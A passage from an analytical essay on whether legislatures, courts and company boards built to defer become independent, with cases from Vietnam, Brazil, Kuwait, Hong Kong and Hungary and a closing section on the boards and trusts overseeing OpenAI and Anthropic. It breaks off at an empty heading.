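Others objected that the railway would leave large debts to the next generation and that ordinary people could not afford the fares. On June 19, the last day of the session, deputies voted on two versions of a resolution. DTiNews' *National Assembly rejects bullet train project* (2010) reports that neither won a majority. Nguyen (2024), in *The Political Economy of Vietnam's North-South High-Speed Rail Project*, reports 37% in favour and 41% against, while Thailand Construction's *Vietnam's gravy train derailed* gives 157 votes in favour and 178 against. The two counts may refer to different versions. The assembly had never before rejected a major government proposal, according to Associated Press' *Vietnamese legislators reject $56B bullet train in rare move against communist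 leaders*.

The deputies had clearly defied the government, but it is much less certain that they had defied the Party's leaders. *Vietnam legislature evolving, but still communist* (2010), an AFP news report reposted by the banned opposition party Viet Tan, quotes Le Dang Doanh, a former economic adviser to the government. He said that the Politburo, the Party's top body, had not endorsed the railway, so deputies were free to vote as they liked. If the Politburo had passed a resolution, the deputies who were Party members would have had to accept it. David Koh, a specialist at a Singapore research institute, also said that some of the highest leaders did not support the project.

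But Nguyen writes that both the Politburo and the larger Central Committee had approved the railway. He cites a Vietnamese news story from July 2009, so the leaders may have approved it and then lost enthusiasm as the public debate grew. Doanh had campaigned against the railway, but he and Koh were speaking within days of the vote, and their account better explains why so many Party members felt able to refuse. A member of the opposition party gave the same explanation a year later in Brown (2011), *Political Rivalry May Change Leadership in One-Party Vietnam*, though he was unlikely to know what the Politburo had discussed.

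Party leaders can gain when deputies attack the government. In November 2010 Nguyen Minh Thuyet, a deputy who had opposed the railway, called on live television for a vote of confidence in the prime minister over the debts of a state company. Nobody punished him. Schuler, in *United Front*, argues that Party leaders allow such criticism so that the public blames ministers instead of the Party. *Position Taking or Position Ducking* (2018), his automated analysis of the assembly's debates, found that deputies took positions on prominent issues only when the Party had delegated those issues to the government. The railway was such an issue, so the assembly's refusal in 2010 is good evidence of independence from ministers but weak evidence of independence from the Party.

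The vote stopped the railway, but the government kept studying it. By the end of August the government had accepted Japanese help to study shorter sections, as deputies had suggested, DTiNews reports. In November, according to DTiNews, the transport minister told deputies that feasibility studies of the project were continuing because they had withheld approval but not banned further study.

When the proposal for the whole line came back in 2024, the Party's leaders approved it before the assembly voted. In September the Politburo agreed to submit it to the Central Committee before the government asked for a parliamentary vote (The Investor, *Vietnam top decision-makers greenlight much awaited high-speed railway*). The Central Committee approved it that month. The assembly approved it on November 30, with 443 of 454 deputies in favour (Minh Hue, 2024, *Vietnam parliament greenlights $67 bln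 North-South high-speed railway project*). The Diplomat (2025) calls this rubber-stamping a Politburo decision.

The railway had also become easier to afford, since Vietnam's economy had grown and the estimated cost was now only about 16% of annual output. Deputies who had worried about debt in 2010 could sincerely have changed their minds. But Nguyen reports that experts still doubted the line would attract enough passengers, and the government had not scaled it down to the shorter sections that deputies once preferred. The agreement among the leaders probably explains the near-unanimous vote better than affordability does.

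### Who changes the bills

A legislature that never rejects a bill may still amend many. *Authoritarian Amendments* (Noble 2020) proposes that amendments in authoritarian legislatures can arise because ministries often send a bill to parliament before they have finished arguing about it among themselves. The paper draws on statistics from several countries and detailed evidence from Russia. Several other scholars have treated such amendments as a sign of the members' influence.

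In principle, the cabinet settles disagreements between ministries before a bill reaches parliament. But the ministry drafting a bill usually knows more about it than the others do, and they cannot easily watch everything it drafts or trust it to keep to a compromise. Noble argues that a divided government can use the legislature to deal with these problems. Once the bill is before parliament, other ministries can read the text and seek changes through the deputies if they object.

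Suppose the defence ministry drafts a bill at 10, the finance ministry wants 2, and they settle on 6 while the bill is in committee. The final law is the same as in the agenda-setter model, but the median member's preference did not affect it. The name on the amendment is little help in determining which process produced the law, since a deputy can sign a text that a ministry wrote.

Bills on which the ministries agree are a better test of whether members have power of their own. Members with such power should sometimes change these bills too, especially when the proposals are far from what members want. If the changes come from rivalry between ministries, these bills should pass almost untouched. The same test works for outright refusals. In Vietnam, deputies refused the railway when the leaders were apparently divided, and all but 11 of those voting approved it once the leaders had agreed.

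## How founders take power back, and how often gains last

Vietnam's government lost the railway vote in 2010, left the assembly unchanged, and got its approval fourteen years later. Many founders are less patient and close the body, move its powers elsewhere, or change its rules and members until it agrees with them again. The consequences for them depend mainly on who outside the body will defend it, how much they still need its approval, and who controls the soldiers and the money.

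### Closure: Brazil in 1968

Brazil's armed forces took power in 1964 but left Congress open. Vasconcelos, in *Os militares e a legitimidade do regime ditatorial (1964-1968)*, treats the decision to keep it open as part of the regime's search for legitimacy. In 1968 an opposition deputy, Márcio Moreira Alves, criticised the military in the Chamber of Deputies, and the military demanded that the chamber let the courts try him. On December 12 the deputies refused by 216 votes to 141. A N.Z. Press Association wire report, *Military Alert In Brazil*, called the vote a stunning rejection by a "usually pliant Congress".

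The government's own party, Arena, supplied 94 of the 216 votes. If those deputies had voted with the government, it would have won 235 to 122. They had their own reason to refuse, since any of them might one day need protection for something said in the chamber. Moreira Alves (2000) appealed to this interest in a speech before the vote, printed decades later in the chamber's official record. He told his colleagues that chance had made him a symbol of the legislature's most essential right, and that the case went beyond him and the parties.

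One day after the refusal, on December 13, President Artur da Costa e Silva issued Institutional Act No. 5 and closed Congress. The act, which no court could review, suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court, and let the president remove elected politicians.

Congress could not resist, but the president lost some support. According to *Sobre as origens e motivações do Ato Institucional 5*, the big newspapers, which had cheered the 1964 coup, received the act coldly, and the United States reduced its backing at least for a while. Arena also mattered less afterward, so the regime had fewer civilian allies.

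Brazil's generals needed Congress again within a year of closing it. President Costa e Silva fell ill in 1969, and the officers who took over did not want his civilian vice president to succeed him. They reopened Congress in October to elect General Emílio Médici, who received 293 votes, with none for anyone else.

### Closure: Kuwait since 2024

Kuwait's rulers have closed their elected assembly three times. The constitution of 1962 let the assembly pass laws, approve the budget, question ministers and vote on the emir's choice of crown prince. Al Jasser and Brown (2025) write in *Will Kuwait’s Parliamentary Democracy Be Restored, Reformed, or Repudiated?* that any early habit of deference between the assembly and the ruling family disappeared long ago.

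Kuwait's emirs closed the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986 to 1992, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* (Al Jasser and Brown date the first closure to 1978). Both emirs promised to amend the constitution before restoring the assembly, but neither amended it, and the assembly returned with all its formal powers. Former members and civic groups had campaigned for its return each time. During the Iraqi occupation of 1990, the exiled ruling family also promised leading Kuwaitis that it would restore the constitution, and after the war the United States pressed the emir to keep that promise.

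Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, emir since December 2023, had threatened a third closure as crown prince in June 2022, when he dissolved the assembly and warned voters of "other measures of heavy impact" if the old conflicts returned. The threat did little to restrain members, because voters decided who kept a seat and re-elected many of the same people. He dissolved the assembly again in February 2024, and the opposition won 29 of the 50 seats in the April election. On May 10, before the new members could meet, he suspended the assembly and seven articles of the constitution for up to four years.

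The emir used his new freedom within a month, naming a crown prince without a vote. In March 2025 he decreed a debt law that allows the state to borrow up to 30 billion dinars, or about $97 billion. Members had blocked such a law since the previous one expired in 2017, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development* (2025) recounts.

He also faced less resistance than the emir of 1986. Oil brings in more than 90% of government revenue, so he did not need the assembly to approve taxes. The United States said only that it was monitoring the situation. Many Kuwaitis were tired of a system that had produced ten cabinet resignations and four elections between 2020 and 2024, and there was little visible protest.

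Closing parliament has deprived the emir of information. Previously, when a rumour spread, a member could question the minister, who had to answer officially. After the suspension, Al Jasser and Brown report, a rumour about later retirement and smaller pensions led more than 2,300 teachers to apply for early retirement before the government denied it.

Kuwait's assembly was still closed in September 2026. The emir had promised a committee to review the constitution within six months, but a year and a half after the suspension he had not formed one. The four-year suspension period ends in May 2028, and International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) points out that there is no clear mechanism for bringing the assembly back.

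Kuwait's courts are meanwhile punishing former members for their opposition. On September 5, 2026, the country's highest appeal court sentenced five of them to one to three years in prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). It convicted twelve more without imposing a penalty. The charges mostly concerned social media posts, including criticism of a compulsory fingerprinting scheme, rather than votes in the chamber.

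If the past is a guide, Kuwait's assembly will return and be as difficult as before. *The emir has just put parliament and the constitution on the backburner*, an essay in Middle East Transparent, notes that the 2024 suspension order is worded almost identically to the 1976 one, and that the parliaments that followed the first two suspensions were hardly docile. But the Congressional Research Service's *Kuwait* finds that this emir suspended more articles of the constitution than his predecessors did, which may let his decrees stand without later review by the legislature.

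Kuwait's emir has also changed who could vote for a future assembly. The government has withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people. Many were women who had gained it through marriage, but others were political opponents or members of tribes that tended to support the opposition. Khaleej Times' *Kuwait amends nationality law; naturalised citizens no longer eligible to vote* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the emir took the vote away from all naturalised citizens, who previously gained it after 30 years. An assembly elected in 2028 could have its old powers but far fewer members inclined to use them.

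### When closure is worth the cost

Suppose that refusals cost the founder *L* a year, that the body's approval and information are worth *V* a year, and that a closure would last *T* years. Closing the body also has a one-time cost *F*, such as protests or lost foreign support. The founder gains from closure when

(L − V)·T > F

Closing an oversight body benefits its founder only if the harm it would have done him, minus its usefulness to him, exceeds the damage he suffers from closing it. For example, if the body would do him 5 units of harm and 3 units of good each year for four years, closure is worthwhile only if that damage is below 8 units. In Kuwait, oil made the assembly less useful to the emir, because he could pay most of his bills without it, and the weak foreign response made closure less damaging. A body's usefulness can also rise suddenly, as it did in Brazil when the generals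 needed Congress to elect a president.

A founder who can keep the body and make it agree does better. If a compliant legislature still provides 2 of those 3 units of value, the founder avoids the refusals and loses only 1 unit a year, so the total gain over the same four years is 16 instead of 8. The quieter countermeasures are therefore attractive to any founder with the votes or legal authority to use them.

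### Moving power elsewhere: the Soviet Union in 1990

Mikhail Gorbachev had that authority only because another legislature, the Congress of People's Deputies, gave it to him. In December 1990 the Congress, the larger body that elected the Supreme Soviet, passed laws expanding the president's powers. The laws replaced the cabinet, which answered to parliament, with one that answered directly to him, and created several other institutions under his control. The Supreme Soviet kept meeting, and its deputies could still vote on a new prime minister, as they did a month later, but the government no longer answered to them once it was in office.

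Moving a body's power elsewhere takes no soldiers and leaves the body in place, so its defenders have less to rally around. But it requires another place to put the power and someone with the authority to move it. Gorbachev found both in the Congress, although its members didn't reliably obey him either and at first rejected his choice of vice president.

Gorbachev gained little by taking control of the cabinet from the Soviet legislature, because he was losing control of the money. The Christian Science Monitor reported that in the same week the parliament of Russia, the largest republic, led by Boris Yeltsin, cut its planned contribution to the central budget by about three-quarters, from 119 billion rubles to 29 billion. The Soviet Union broke up a year later.

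### Changing the rules and the members: Hong Kong

Hong Kong's government long relied on a voting rule to keep its Legislative Council from making policy. Between 2012 and 2016, voters in geographic districts elected 35 of the 70 members. The other 35 held functional seats, which mostly represented professions and businesses and went largely to supporters of the government. Under the rule, which Smyth, Bianco and Chan call split voting in *Legislative Rules in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes*, a government bill needed a simple majority of the whole chamber, but a member's proposal needed a majority in each half.

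With everyone present, a government bill could pass with 36 votes, but a member's proposal could fail with 52, because 18 functional members could block it even if the other 17 and all 35 geographic members supported it. Members could speak and vote freely, and the opposition could win seats in honest elections, without having much effect on the law. Smyth and colleagues add that ordinary citizens rarely know or understand such rules, so a government can use them without provoking much anger.

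The rule could block members' proposals but could not ensure that the government's passed. The council voted down a plan to screen candidates for chief executive by a large margin, after the government's allies failed to coordinate an attempt to delay the vote. Opposition politicians then hoped to win a majority in the September 2020 election and use it to vote against the budget. The government postponed the election, citing the pandemic. In March 2021 Beijing enlarged the council to 90 seats, cut the seats filled by voters in geographic districts from 35 to 20, and set up a committee to vet every candidate.

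By 2019 the authorities had already tried to impose political tests on candidates for the council and for chief executive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the authorities did this because government supporters were winning more geographic seats, which made the two halves of the chamber more alike and split voting less effective. By 2020 the authorities had a more urgent reason, because the council might gain a hostile majority. Beijing could act easily because it didn't need the council's consent and controlled the police. Hong Kong still has a legislature that debates and approves bills.

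### Changing the rules and the members: Hungary

Hungary's Constitutional Court had been striking down laws for two decades when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, took office in 2010. Fidesz had won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution without any other party, and it used this majority to make the court more deferential.

In Hungary, Fidesz first changed the committee that nominated Constitutional Court judges. Each party in parliament had held one place on it, so the government needed some opposition support. Fidesz allocated the places in proportion to seats in parliament, which let it choose nominees alone. In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance payments. In November parliament responded by amending the constitution to bar the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws, and passed a revised version of the tax. In 2011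 it raised the number of judges from 11 to 15 and filled the new seats. A 2013 amendment barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

The French government accepted a similarly unexpected decision from its Constitutional Council in 1971 because amending the constitution would have required the Senate's agreement. Fidesz could amend Hungary's constitution without anyone else's agreement, so the European Union and the many lawyers who objected could not block it.

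*Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design* (Rogers, 2026) explains why governments like to work through parliamentary procedure. The rules often sit in lower-level regulations that few people outside parliament follow, and breaches are hard to challenge in court. Changing them therefore does a government less political damage than changing a statute. In Hungary, Poland and El Salvador, governments used fast-track procedures to pass constitutional amendments and other sweeping reforms within days, and Poland's parliament capped some speeches at 30 seconds.

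Founders can change a rule easily only while few people notice the change or can do anything about it. In 1989, the Soviet government changed its voting rule in front of the deputies it had just lost to, and it lost again.

### What the data on legislatures contain

All these cases are famous enough for people to have written about them. Data on legislatures that nobody chose for being dramatic give a better idea of what usually happens.

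In *Contested or established?*, Wilson and Woldense tracked 16 powers in the legislatures of 181 countries from 1900 to 2017. Six were powers in law, such as the right to approve treaties, and ten concerned practice, such as whether members regularly question ministers. Their data came from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which surveys more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. They coded each power as present or absent and counted how many each legislature had each year, finding an average of 7.6.

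The number of powers a legislature held changed from one year to the next 1,230 times, and 987 of these changes (80%) involved a single power. Single-power changes made up about 76% of gains and 86% of losses. The largest changes, such as from 2 powers to 10, were all gains. Wilson and Woldense infer that legislatures strengthen faster than they weaken.

There are two reasons to doubt this inference. First, the paper also reports the share of single-step gains separately for countries at three levels of democracy, and those shares run from 84% to 90%, which cannot average to the 76% reported for all gains. Gaps in the democracy scores may explain the difference, but until someone resolves it, the overall 80% is more reliable than the comparison between gains and losses. Second, experts cannot rate the powers of a legislature that no longer exists. The count may therefore miss the most abrupt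 losses, because a closure like Brazil's probably drops out instead of appearing as a fall from several powers to none.

The powers themselves vary with how democratic a country's elections are. The table divides the yearly observations into three equal groups.

| Level of electoral democracy | Average number of powers | Powers that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 3.7 | Passing laws in practice; introducing bills; a head of state who would probably fail to dissolve the legislature |
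| Middle third | 6.3 | A legal right to pass laws; approval of wars and treaties |
| Highest third | 9.9 | Control of the legislature's own funds; investigating and questioning the executive; oversight by opposition parties |

Legislatures seem to gain basic lawmaking powers first and serious oversight powers last. This is plausible, because a founder can more easily tolerate members who pass his bills than members who investigate him. But the table compares different countries, and a single legislature need not gain its powers in that order. The European Parliament, for example, could dismiss the executive decades before it could block an ordinary law.

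### Shifts between executives and legislatures

Chaisty and Power (2021), in *Does Power Always Flow to the Executive?*, tested Max Weber's 1917 prediction that power would drift from parliaments to governments. They used V-Dem ratings for 2,020 country-years in democracies and semi-democracies between 1976 and 2014. For each country-year, they recorded whether the balance of power had moved towards the legislature, towards the executive or not at all.

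Legislatures gained power on oversight in 15.3% of the years and executives in 9.9%. On lawmaking, legislatures gained power in 4.3% of the years and executives in 4.6%. Nothing changed in the remaining years, about 75% for oversight and 91% for lawmaking. Weber's prediction fails for this period and these countries, since executives gained power less often than legislatures on oversight and about as often on lawmaking.

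Shifts in oversight power were much more common in the less democratic countries in the sample. The chance of no change was 34 percentage points higher at the highest level of electoral democracy than at the lowest. Shifts in both directions were also more common where legislatures were split among many parties. An economic crisis raised the chance that the legislature would gain oversight power the following year from 13% to 18%, although many scholars had expected crises to help executives. The statistical models explain only a small part of the variation, so they are unreliable for predicting what will happen in any particular country.

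A shift in these data does not always mean that a body gained independence or that its founder took power back. Chaisty and Power list changes like Hungary's new constitution of 2011 as gains for the executive. They also include Angela Merkel's large election victory in Germany in 2013, after which parliament agreed with her more but had lost no rights.

The figures also don't measure how long gains last. That would require following each gain until it ended, which neither study did. The counts of 309 yearly gains in legislative oversight and 199 losses don't show that about a third of the gains survived, because one bad year can undo a decade of gains, and some of the losses may have reversed gains from before 1976.

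### What expert ratings miss

These studies offer only indirect evidence about bodies created to defer. Experts who rate a legislature are not asked whether its founder expected it to obey, so a parliament designed to be strong and one designed to be weak can receive the same score. A one-step change in a score can also reflect a trivial or an enormous change in power. In the count of 16 powers, for example, the right to grant pardons counts as much as the right to pass laws.

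Wilson and Woldense left out the right to approve ministers because it depends heavily on whether a country has a parliamentary or presidential system. That is sensible for comparing legislatures worldwide, but it omits the power that Soviet deputies used first in 1989. Chaisty and Power left out autocracies, including China, Vietnam and Kuwait.

### The selection problem

Cases collected from books and newspapers overstate how often oversight bodies rebel. Historians write about the Grand Council of Fascism because it voted against Mussolini, but few people write about a provincial council that approved everything for forty years and then merged with its neighbour.

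The distortion can be large. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deferential bodies become independent. If somebody writes about all 20 but only 1% of the other 980, a reader will find about 30 cases, and two-thirds of them will be bodies that became independent, even though the true rate is 2%.

Refusal rates from individual bodies have the same problem. The rates for Soviet ministers, European commissioners and Mexican presidential bills are useful for measuring how a body behaves once it has begun to refuse. But scholars and reporters noticed these bodies because they had begun to refuse, so the rates cannot be used to estimate how many others ever will.

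The evidence on China's local congresses comes closer to a fair sample, because Manion's count of defeated Party candidates covers the whole country. But Manion counted lost elections, and leaders in Beijing had accepted in advance that some candidates would lose.

Some errors run in the opposite direction. When a founder drops a bill for fear of defeat, there is no refusal to count, and a rule like Hong Kong's can suppress a body's independence for years without producing anything a newspaper would report. Successful pressure on founders and successful control by them are therefore both easy to overlook, and there is no good reason to think these omissions cancel out.

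### What base rate can be defended

Nobody can currently defend a figure for the share of deferential bodies that become independent, or for the share of those that stay independent. Either figure would require a list of bodies that founders expected to approve their decisions when they created or kept them, compiled without regard to what happened to the bodies later. It would also require a fixed period, because the share depends on how long the bodies are followed. A body with a 1% chance of becoming independent each year has a 26% chance of doing so within thirty years.

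In countries with at least some political competition, the balance of power between legislature and executive usually stays the same from one year to the next. If every country had the same 4.3% yearly chance of a gain in the legislature's lawmaking power, about 36% of legislatures would see at least one gain in a decade. The real share is probably lower because the gains cluster in less stable countries. Most of these gains would also fall well short of independence.

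The best forecast for a legislature in a closed autocracy is also that its powers won't change next year. Wilson and Woldense found fewer gains in the least democratic third of their observations than in the other two, and most of those gains were of a single power. Neither dataset covers party councils, courts or company boards, so forecasts about them have to be based on their rules, their members and the founder's means of control.

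## Company boards and trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most company boards have more formal power than the bodies described so far, because directors can dismiss the chief executive, but they seldom use that power. Myles Mace interviewed American executives and directors for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) and found that most boards gave advice and approved what the president proposed. The president usually chose the directors, who asked few hard questions and acted on their own mainly in a crisis, such as the president's sudden death or disastrous results.

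Later evidence is similar. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examined the board minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Management gave the directors only one option on 99% of issues, and they disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. But in 63% of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative or voted differently from the chief executive at least once.

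### When directors dissent

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models directors who bargain with the chief executive over who will fill empty seats. A chief executive with good results is hard to replace and can use this to get friendlier directors. After bad results, the directors are in the stronger bargaining position and can add more independent colleagues. The model therefore predicts that a board will become more deferential the longer a successful chief executive stays.

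Success also makes it less useful to ask questions. Suppose directors rate a likely replacement at 0 and the present chief executive at *e*, and an investigation would move their rating up or down by *d* with equal probability. They would replace the chief executive only if the rating fell below 0, so when e is between 0 and d, the investigation is worth

(d − e)/2

If d is 2 and e is 1, the investigation is worth 0.5, and directors should carry it out if it costs them less than that. If e is 3, the chief executive remains better than any replacement even after bad news, so directors have no reason to investigate.

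In the model in Warther's *Board Effectiveness and Board Dissent* (1998), management can eject a director who votes against it and loses. Directors who have doubts therefore tend to keep quiet until the evidence is bad enough that their colleagues probably share those doubts. Votes are usually unanimous, but the board can still discipline a chief executive who performs very badly. Losing the board seat is the penalty c in the condition p > c/(b + c).

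### OpenAI's board before November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors, with a cap on their profits. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, could dismiss the chief executive, and chose their own successors. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. OpenAI advised investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

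Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, and the other six could not agree on replacements, The New York Times reported. Three of the six worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The departures had lowered a majority from five votes to four, so Sutskever and the three outside directors could act without Altman and Brockman.

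Sutskever described his part in Altman's removal when he testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He used a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak, and he did not give it to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. His account fits Warther's model closely, since he had not changed his mind about Altman in November 2023 but could finally count a majority.

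Toner gave further reasons in a podcast in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures several times. She also said that Altman tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI. If he did, she had good reason to think that waiting was dangerous too.

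### The dismissal and its reversal

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision moments before the public did. Brockman resigned that day.

Investors had no vote but could apply pressure in other ways. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital wanted Altman back. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. The directors held out through the weekend and on Sunday night appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

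On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join them there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft received a non-voting seat.

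Altman had to stay off the board until March 2024 and accept an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

### Whether the board was independent

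One reading of these events is that the board proved its independence, since four directors decided against the chief executive's known wishes and nobody legally overruled them. The other is that the board's formal power failed because staff and investors could take their work and money elsewhere.

The second reading explains the outcome better. The directors showed independence of mind, but their decision lasted only five days, so the board fails the test for independence in practice. Mussolini's opponents on the Grand Council had a king with soldiers to enforce their vote, while OpenAI's directors had only their legal right to act, and nobody essential to the company's survival was willing to support them.

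Suppose that the directors valued Altman's removal at *g*, that losing the whole staff would cost them *w*, and that they expected a share *s* of the staff to leave. They should hold out when

g > s·w

If g is 2 and w is 10, the directors can accept losing up to 20% of the staff. Over 90% had signed a letter threatening to leave. Many signatories might have stayed, since signing was easier than moving, but the directors had only days to judge how many would leave.

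Even for directors whose duty was to humanity, w could have been large. The New York Times reported that Toner told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But Microsoft's offer meant that the same people would probably have continued the same research at a company where the nonprofit had no authority. A director who cared nothing for OpenAI's market value could still regard that as a bad result.

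The directors' silence probably made things worse. Employees knew Altman, had money at stake in the share sale, and heard almost nothing specific against him. A detailed explanation might have kept some of them from signing. It would have been less likely to persuade the investors, who had no reason to want the person responsible for OpenAI's growth to leave.

### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In May 2024 the new board created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

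On October 28, 2025, OpenAI finished reorganising its ownership. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It received about 26% of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27%, but it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors.

OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because both supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions that included these:

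- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company board's meetings.
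- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.

The last condition shows how little separation there was between the two boards. When the deal closed, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The power to replace the company's directors is therefore held mostly by those directors themselves.

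The default rule also favours management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's policy on severe risks, under which the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. A release therefore seems to go ahead unless the members step in. They would have to act against a launch that management had already planned, and could not block it simply by withholding approval, as the European Parliament could by withholding its opinions.

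The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays until the company had taken certain safety measures. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders cannot apply the test for independence to the committee because they cannot see what management first proposed.

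If the members stopped a release, they would be more likely to prevail than the directors were in 2023. A delay of a few weeks would hurt employees and investors much less than losing a chief executive, so fewer of them would threaten to leave. The Soviet deputies had a similar advantage when they rejected individual ministers before challenging anything larger.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

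Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and the next year started their own company, which is also a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main addition to that legal form. The form lets directors weigh the public's interests against profit, and the trust lets people with no financial stake choose most of those directors. According to Anthropic, the trust has five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

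Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026, amended it in November, and began trading on Nasdaq later that month. The prospectus divides control between two special shares, neither of which gives its holder any of the company's profits. Lichtenberg (2026) explains how they work in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

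The trustees hold the single Class T share, which has no expiry date and lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. The co-founders jointly own the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide, including the other three directors. Public investors buy Class A shares, which never carry more than 49.9% of that vote, however many exist.

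Each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express, so four can decide. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. Public investors therefore have real influence only when the founders deadlock. The Class F share lapses if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days.

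### What the trustees can do

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. As NDTV Profit points out, they exercise their authority by choosing directors. To remove him against the board's wishes, they would have to replace reluctant Class T directors with people willing to act, and all four Class T directors would then have to outvote the other three. Even then, the founders could keep Amodei on the board, because their share lets them elect three of its members.

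The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article published days before the prospectus, had said they could block important decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trustees block decisions through the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice presumably gives trustees time to ask their directors to intervene.

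This power depends on the trustees filling their seats. Jay Kreps, one of the directors they chose, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules before the listing, Amodei, the chief executive, broke ties. So for about five months, the trust had the right to fill a majority of the seats, but Amodei would have won any vote that split the board along those lines.

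### Who chooses and can remove the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so management has no formal vote on who joins. The members in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

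Its previous holder, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee in the hope of a job. But a trustee who might one day want such a post has a reason to stay on good terms with management, even without owning any shares.

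Others can change the trust without the trustees' agreement. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it expected trustees to agree to most amendments but also allowed large supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees. After the listing, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

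The unanimity rule protects the trust more than an ordinary majority would. If each of the seven founders had a 90% chance of agreeing to dissolve it, and they decided independently, they would all agree only 48% of the time. But they have worked together for years and would talk to each other first, so the real chance would be higher. If the founders' own 50.1% counts towards the shareholder majority, they would not need any other shareholders' support. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights, which implies that the founders would need that support.

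### Whether the trustees have opposed management

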